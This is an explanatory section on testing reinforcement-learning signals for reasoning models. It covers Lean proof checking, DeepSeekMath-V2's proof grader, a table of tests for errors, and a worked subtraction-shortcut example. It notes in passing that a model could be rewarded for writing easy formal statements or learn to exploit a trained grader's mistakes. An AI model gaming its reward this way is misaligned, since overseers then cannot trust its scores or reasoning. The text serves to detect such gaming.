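A program can check steps with certainty if the reasoning is in a formal language. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement and its proof are both code. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. Neither a persuasive style nor a miracle step can get a flawed proof accepted, so β, in the notation used earlier, is effectively 0 for the statement as written. This makes Lean suitable for reinforcement learning, with acceptance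 of the proof as the reward.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. By default, it treats plain numerals as natural numbers, and it defines subtraction on natural numbers to stop at 0, so it accepts a proof that 5 − 8 = 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't answer a question about integers. A formal statement can also leave out a case, which makes it too easy to prove, or contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

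If a model writes the formal statements it has to prove, training may reward it for choosing easy ones. Someone else therefore has to write the statement in advance or check that it matches the question. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, but people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before it attempted them.

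A model can also write an unsound explanation in ordinary language and a valid Lean proof of the same result. Lean checks only the proof, so a valid proof is little evidence that the explanation is sound. As with LogicGuide, many questions are hard to formalise.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, instead writes proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained a model to grade these proofs, with a second check on whether the faults it reported were real. The grades served as the reward for a proof writer, which also had to assess its own proofs accurately. As the writer improved, DeepSeek used more computing power to grade new, harder proofs, then trained the grader on the results. With extensive sampling, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This kind of grader needs no formal translation and, unlike an answer key, can detect a missing justification.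 But because the grader is a trained model, the proof writer can in principle learn to exploit its mistakes, whereas it could exploit Lean's core program only if that program had a bug.

### Matching the test to the error

No single test finds every kind of entrenched error. The tests in the first four rows below check the training signal, and a developer can run them before training. The remaining tests check the trained model.

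| Error | Test that reveals it | What the test needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that training teaches the model not to mention | Change only the rationale and see whether the reward moves | Access to the reward code | Pressure that spreads from the final reply |
| Wrong outputs that the checker accepts | Audit sampled outputs before training | A second key or test suite | Mistakes that both sources share |
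| A popular wrong answer that wins the vote | Check the votes by running code | Questions that a program can work out | Mistakes copied from the rationale into the code |
| Wrong answers that convince a judge | Hide the answer until the judge has committed to its own | A judge that can solve the problem | Mistakes that the judge also makes |
| A shortcut that works on the training questions | Ask new questions on which the shortcut should fail | A guess at what the shortcut is | Shortcuts nobody has thought of |
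| Right answers with flawed written steps | Grade the steps against a full solution | Reference solutions and a good grader | Flaws that the rationale doesn't show |
| Answers that don't depend on the rationale | Cut the rationale short, or probe the activations | The ability to rerun or inspect the model | Bad reasoning that the model really uses |
| An invalid step in a general argument | Prove the claim in Lean | A formal statement | A statement that doesn't match the question |

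A hypothetical example shows how the tests work together. A developer plans to train a small model on 1,000 subtractions that have an answer key, such as (−8) − (−5). In each, the first number is larger if the signs are ignored. The developer will also use 200 word problems that have no key, taking the majority vote as the answer to each.

The developer first replaces the rationales in 100 trial rollouts with unrelated text. The rewards stay the same, so they don't depend on the rationale. The developer then audits the answer key against a separately written program and corrects ten entries that had lost a minus sign. Running code to check the votes overturns the majority answer on 30 of the word problems. In several of these, the majority answer was −13 instead of −3. The developer also wants a language model to grade steps later. The model accepts 40% of wrong answers when it sees them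 right away, but only 5% when it has to solve the problem first, so the developer requires this.

After training, the model gets 97% of new questions of the same kind right. But it has learned a shortcut, so it gets only 35% of reversed questions such as (−5) − (−8) right, usually answering −3 instead of 3.

The step grader, now with full solutions to compare against, checks 200 right answers to the original questions and finds the pupil's rule in 24 of them. That 12% is far too low to explain a 65% failure rate on the reversed questions, so the developer looks at the failures. Most of the rationales correctly work out −5 + 8 = 3, but the model then answers −3. It gives the same answer when the developer deletes the rationale. The written derivation has little effect on the answer, so fine-tuning on better derivations probably wouldn't help.

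Lean can show exactly where the rule breaks down. For natural numbers *a* and *b*, treated as integers, the pupil's rule amounts to

(−*a*) − (−*b*) = −|*a* − *b*|.

The rule has no valid proof, because it fails for *a* = 5 and *b* = 8. Lean accepts a proof if the developer adds the assumption that *a* is at least *b*. Every training question met that assumption, so grading against an accurate answer key never penalised the rule.

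The remedy is to add reversed questions to the training set. The model already answers about a third of these correctly, so if that rate is similar across questions, 97% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one right answer to reinforce. Rollouts that follow the rule now get no reward on these questions, and their advantage is negative. After training, the developer repeats the tests on both kinds of question. The developer also tests a kind that appeared in neither set, such as 5 − (−8), because the model may have only learned a second rule for the reversed questions.
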